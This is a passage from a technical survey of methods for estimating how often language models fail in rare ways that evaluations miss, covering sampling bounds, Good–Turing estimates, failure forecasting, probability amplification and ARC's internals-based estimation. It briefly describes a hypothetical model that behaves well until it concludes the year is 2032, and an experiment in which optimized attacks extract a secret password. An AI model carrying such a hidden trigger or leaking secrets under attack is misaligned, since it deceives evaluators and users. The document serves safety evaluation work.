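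Huang and colleagues break failures down by agent configuration and by starting task, but the two breakdowns do not cover the same failures. The counts by configuration add up to 1,244. The counts by starting task cover only 16 of the 22 configurations and add up to 720, although those 16 account for at least 934 failures in the first breakdown. Readers can find this mismatch by comparing the overall counts, as suggested earlier for separate reports.

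More categories do not always mean more information. In Humanity's First Exam, each of the 20 subcategories belongs to one broader category. Totals for the broader categories would be sums of the subcategory totals and could not help locate failures within a subcategory.

Guaranteeing recovery at the values of K in these studies would require far more detailed tables. An evaluation would have to publish all five-way totals for 27 modes, and all six-way totals for the 52 groups of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The ten-attribute catalogue has 860,160 six-way totals, nearly as many as it has individual modes.

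Saban's conversations allow a small trial of ℓ0 recovery on published totals. The paper gives the number of conversations for each skill and for each depth, but not for each combination of the two, which leaves 77 unknown counts. These are counts of test items rather than failures, and all five models passed 42 of the items, but the equation has the same form.

To find the sparsest answer, we split the 18 totals into as many groups as possible in which the skills and the depths have equal sums. A group with r skills and c depths needs at least r + c − 1 combinations. Four groups are possible:

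| Skill totals | Depth totals | Combinations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 38 + 38 + 34 | 110 | 3 |
| 33 + 33 + 30 | 96 | 3 |
| 36 + 33 | 65 + 4 | 3 |
| 31 + 31 + 26 | 61 + 16 + 11 | 5 |

A split into five groups would require 110 and 65 to each equal the sum of a separate set of skill totals. Both sums would have to include 34, and only one skill has that total, so the shortest list has 14 combinations.

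The sparsest answer in the table above is wrong. It assigns every conversation at depth 0 to three skills: error recovery, format consistency and instruction revision. Saban generated the conversations from 110 templates, each at seven depths, and the templates cover all eleven skills. The total for depth 0 is 110, so every template appears there. The true table therefore has at least eleven nonzero entries at depth 0 and at least one at each of the other six depths, for a total of at least 17.

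As usual, the ℓ1 problem has more than one optimal solution. The bounds from a linear programme are correct but establish very little, because the lower bound on the count is zero for all 77 combinations.

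## Sampling experiments: failure modes that never appear in the evaluation

An analyst cannot recover a failure mode from aggregate statistics if the evaluation never triggered it, however many breakdowns the testers publish. The analyst can still calculate how likely an evaluation is to miss a failure mode. Several recent experiments also estimate the risk of rare failures by running the model again or examining its internals.

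### How often a test misses a failure mode

Suppose a random prompt triggers a certain failure with probability p, and the n test prompts are independent. The failure is absent from the test with probability

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np).

A failure with probability 1 in 10,000 per prompt has about an 82% chance of never appearing in a test of 2,000 prompts. With 10,000 prompts the chance is still 37%, and testers would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. If a system has ten such failure modes, a test of 2,000 prompts will reveal about two of them on average.

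The same formula gives an upper bound on the rate of a failure that never appears. If the failure rate p were above 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be below e^(−3), or about 5%. Seeing none therefore gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/n. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a model that typically produces no failures in 2,000 answers. This only shows that the model's failure rate is probably below 0.15%.

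The bound also applies within a slice. In the running example, L3 had no failures in 3,000 prompts, which still allows a failure rate of up to 0.1% in later use. For a combination with only 60 prompts and no failures, the bound is 5%.

### The Good–Turing estimate

The 3/n bound covers a failure that the analyst names in advance. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, covers all the modes that the test missed:

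combined probability of the unseen modes ≈ f₁/n,

where f₁ is the number of modes with exactly one failure. To see why, consider a mode with probability p. On average it contributes p(1 − p)^n to the unseen probability, because that is its size multiplied by its chance of being absent. Its chance of causing exactly one failure is np(1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing this by n gives almost the same number, and adding up over all modes gives the estimate.

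If six failure modes each appear exactly once in a test of 2,000 prompts, the unseen modes have a combined probability of about 0.3%. The standard error is roughly √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n, where n is the number of prompts and f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of modes that appear exactly once and exactly twice. If f₂ is 2, the standard error is about 0.16 percentage points.

The estimate works best when there are many rare modes. If the only rare mode has a probability of 1 in 10,000, it is usually absent from the evaluation, and the estimate is zero even though the mode is missing. About 16% of the time it appears once, and the estimate is then 1 in 2,000 even though nothing is missing. These errors cancel only when averaged over many evaluations.

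Totals by language and task do not give f₁, the number of modes with a single failure, and these modes are among the hardest to recover from totals. Researchers with item-level results can count them. In Huang and colleagues' study of AI agents, 361 of the 1,244 failures were alone in their group, which suggests a 29% chance that the next failure would be of a new kind. This estimate is rough because the choice of tasks and the grouping rules both affected it.

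### Steady failure rates and newly failing prompts

A test can measure the overall failure rate accurately and still miss many of the prompts that can cause failures. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave two small language models 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench, five times each in a short run and 150 times each in a long one. Qwen 2.5 7B gave unsafe answers 7.50% of the time in the short run and 7.54% in the long one, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma 3n E4B, the rate was 0.63% in both runs, while the number of failing prompts rose from 84 to 290.

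Broadwater and Broadwater then trained a classifier on the shorter run to predict which of the apparently safe prompts would fail in the longer one. The classifier used each prompt's wording and meaning. They tested it on groups of prompts not seen in training. Of the 10% of prompts it ranked riskiest for Qwen, 40.8% failed in the longer run, compared with 16.0% of all apparently safe prompts. For Gemma, the figures were 7.1% and 3.8%.

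For Qwen, ranking prompts by their similarity to those that had already failed worked almost as well as the classifier, with 2.40 times the average failure rate compared with 2.54. The method may therefore mostly find failures similar to those already known. It requires only the prompts, a judge and the ability to run the model repeatedly, and it returns a list of prompts to investigate. Broadwater and Broadwater do not treat the scores as calibrated failure rates.

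The results also depend on an automated judge. One of the two researchers scored 200 answers without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with it on 80.0% of them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.598. The researcher agreed with 81.1% of the judge's failure labels, and the judge caught 76.0% of the failures the researcher identified.

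These percentages imply that the judge wrongly flagged 17 of 104 good answers. The sample seems to contain a much higher share of failures than the benchmark, so this error rate probably does not apply to the whole test. But even a much lower rate would matter, because every prompt has 150 chances to fail. If the judge wrongly flagged one good answer in 1,000, about 14% of prompts with no real failures would appear to fail at least once. Such errors could explain why the classifier's predictions worked if they depended on a prompt's subject, but not if they were spread evenly over the prompts.

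### Extrapolating from near misses

Even if a model never fails in a test, it may come closer to failing on some prompts than on others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to predict failures among a much larger number of queries. For each query they measure the *elicitation probability* p, the chance that a random answer shows a specified behaviour, and convert it to a score:

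ψ = −log(−log p).

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the highest score often rises by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in queries. The method fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extends it. Suppose one query in 100 has a score above −1.5 (an elicitation probability of 1.1%) and one in 1,000 has a score above −1.2 (3.6%). Extending the line to one query in 100,000 gives a score of −0.6, or a probability of 16%.

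Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. For four Claude models, the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the other 28% of predictions must have been off by an average of at least about 3.5 orders of magnitude. The predictions were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

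The forecast requires token probabilities or many answers to each query. It estimates how often a behaviour the analyst has already specified will occur, but not which future queries will cause it. It also assumes that the evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distributions differ.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast can fail even when the distributions match. If the evaluation happens to miss a rare kind of input that produces the worst case in deployment, the forecast is too low because all the highest evaluation scores come from common inputs. The abstract of an earlier version, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (2026), described a typical bias towards over-prediction, which a missing failure mode offsets. Schwarzer and Niekum tested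 how eleven models responded to real user prompts marked as toxic, looking for replies that started with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven.

They propose fine-tuning the model itself until the forecast becomes accurate. In one experiment, a model holds a secret password and users try to extract it. Specially optimized attacks make up 0.32% of the prompts. An evaluation set of 44 prompts therefore contains none of them about 87% of the time, while the 891 deployment prompts usually include at least one. After fine-tuning, the squared forecast error on new passwords was about 60 times smaller, and the highest probability of a leak fell by about 40 orders of magnitude.

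Training for predictability alone can be dangerous. In a version without the usual safeguards, the forecast improved but the highest leak probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The method also requires access to the model's weights and examples of the rare inputs. Schwarzer and Niekum tested it only on kinds of task they had used in training, so the results do not show that it prepares a developer for a failure mode nobody has thought of.

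### Making rare failures common

Reichherzer and colleagues measure a failure where it is common and work back to where it is rare. In their main example, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write code that compares secret tokens in constant time. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Their method, ALE, has three steps:

1. *Amplify*: compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after fine-tuning, and push them in the opposite direction. The setting α is −1 for the fine-tuned model, 0 for the original and positive beyond that, where failures should be more common.
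2. *Locate*: use unlabelled answers to choose an α at which failures are frequent but the logarithm of the failure rate still seems to follow a straight line.
3. *Estimate*: label about 1,000 answers at that setting. The proportion that fail gives the rate, and the token probabilities of the failed answers give the slope of the line, which leads back to the rate at α = −1.

In the example, 124 of 1,024 answers (12%) failed at α = 4.5. The fine-tuned model is 5.5 steps away. If the slope were 1.5 per step, its failure rate would be 12% × e^(−8.25), or about 0.003%. An error of 0.2 in the slope would change this estimate by a factor of three.

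Despite this sensitivity, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts, which can require hundreds of thousands of answers. The two worst estimates for longer pieces of code were 0.12 and 5.03 times the direct count. Reichherzer and colleagues also tried *importance sampling*, which reweights the amplified model's failures by how likely the target model is to produce them. This worked well when failures took a single form. But in one task the amplified model produced none of the target's failing programs, and the reweighted estimate was 0.013 times the direct count.

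ALE needs the token probabilities of both versions of the model, and it estimates the rate of a failure the analyst has already defined. The evidence so far comes from one model and short coding tasks.

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate and locate the failures at the same time. They created about 100,000 versions of each of nine school maths problems by varying the names and numbers. Their method first samples versions at random, then samples more often from the values that caused failures. Importance sampling corrects the estimated rate for this uneven selection.

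The failures were often highly concentrated. In a problem about juggling, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. A one-way breakdown by that fraction would also have shown this concentration, but few testers would think to publish one.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the method needed up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling to reach the same precision. On another problem, where the same model's failures were more evenly spread, the method saved almost no runs. Kim and colleagues scored a majority vote over several answers, which filters out random errors and makes failures look more concentrated than they would in single answers.

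The method also depends on finding its first failure by chance. With a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, ten rounds of 1,000 versions would contain no failures about 90% of the time, so the sampling would stay uniform. Some combinations of model and problem produced no failures in a million samples. For these, Kim and colleagues report an upper bound of 0.00053%, which is higher than 3/n because they use a 99% confidence interval.

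### Estimates from a model's internals

Internals-based methods are designed to estimate the probability of a failure without producing an example. The approach originated at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes experiments on small transformers with one, two or four layers. The methods had to estimate how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely next one, given random inputs from one of eight distributions. The true probabilities were between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each method was limited to about 65,000 model runs, so ordinary sampling would usually produce no examples of the event.

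ARC's best internals-based method splits the model's final activations for each of n inputs into two parts and treats the parts as independent. Combining every first part with every second part gives n² artificial activations, and the estimate is the fraction of these that would produce the token. This estimate can be above zero even if none of the n inputs produced the token. The method beat ordinary sampling but did worse than importance sampling, which looks for inputs that make the token more likely.

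ARC argues that importance sampling must fail in some cases. A cryptographic hash function turns an input into a seemingly random string, and nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen string. Yet anyone can easily estimate the probability of that string by treating the output as random. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers may be unable to write convincing documents from 2032, but examining the model's internals might reveal the rule.

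According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the organization refocused its research in 2025 on outperforming random sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) achieves this for simple neural networks with random weights, and ARC has launched a public contest to improve the algorithms. Trained networks are much harder because training gives their weights a structure that the estimate must account for. A researcher at ARC, writing in a personal capacity, says the organization does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. It has also spent little time on realistic inputs. These methods are therefore far from estimating how often a deployed language model fails.

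### What published totals still offer an outsider

| Method | What the analyst needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| 3/n bound | Number of trials, with zero failures | Upper limit on a rate |
| Good–Turing | Number of modes with exactly one failure | Combined rate of unseen modes |
| Broadwater and Broadwater | Prompts, a judge and repeated runs | Location, as a ranking |
| Jones and colleagues | Token probabilities or many answers per query | Rate |
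| Schwarzer and Niekum | Model weights and examples of rare inputs | Rate, for a retrained model |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Token probabilities of two versions of the model | Rate |
| Kim and colleagues | Adjustable problems, correct answers and repeated runs | Rate and location |
| ARC | Model internals and a defined input distribution | Rate |
| Recovery from totals | Published totals and slice sizes | Share and location of some modes that occurred |

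Someone who has only the published report cannot use most of these methods. The model may be unavailable, or the developer may have changed it since the evaluation. Recovery from totals can still identify some of the failures that occurred, and a linear programme can put limits on others.

The totals are more useful to an outsider who can also run the model, because the outsider can use them to choose which prompts to test. In the running example, the totals do not establish whether the system ever fails on (L1,T1). If the three tasks are equally common in L1, the true failure rate for that combination is about 3.2%, and 94 new prompts of that kind would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Getting the same chance by drawing prompts from the whole test would take about 1,400.

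The main objection to asking for richer totals is that anyone who can get them could often get the individual results, or at least the full table of prompts and failures for every combination of labels. That table would make recovery unnecessary and would also provide the counts for the 3/n bound and the Good–Turing estimate.

If the testers have discarded their records or will not answer requests, the outsider has only the published totals. If the testers will publish only a few more numbers, one should be the number of failure modes seen exactly once, because it helps readers judge how much the test has missed.
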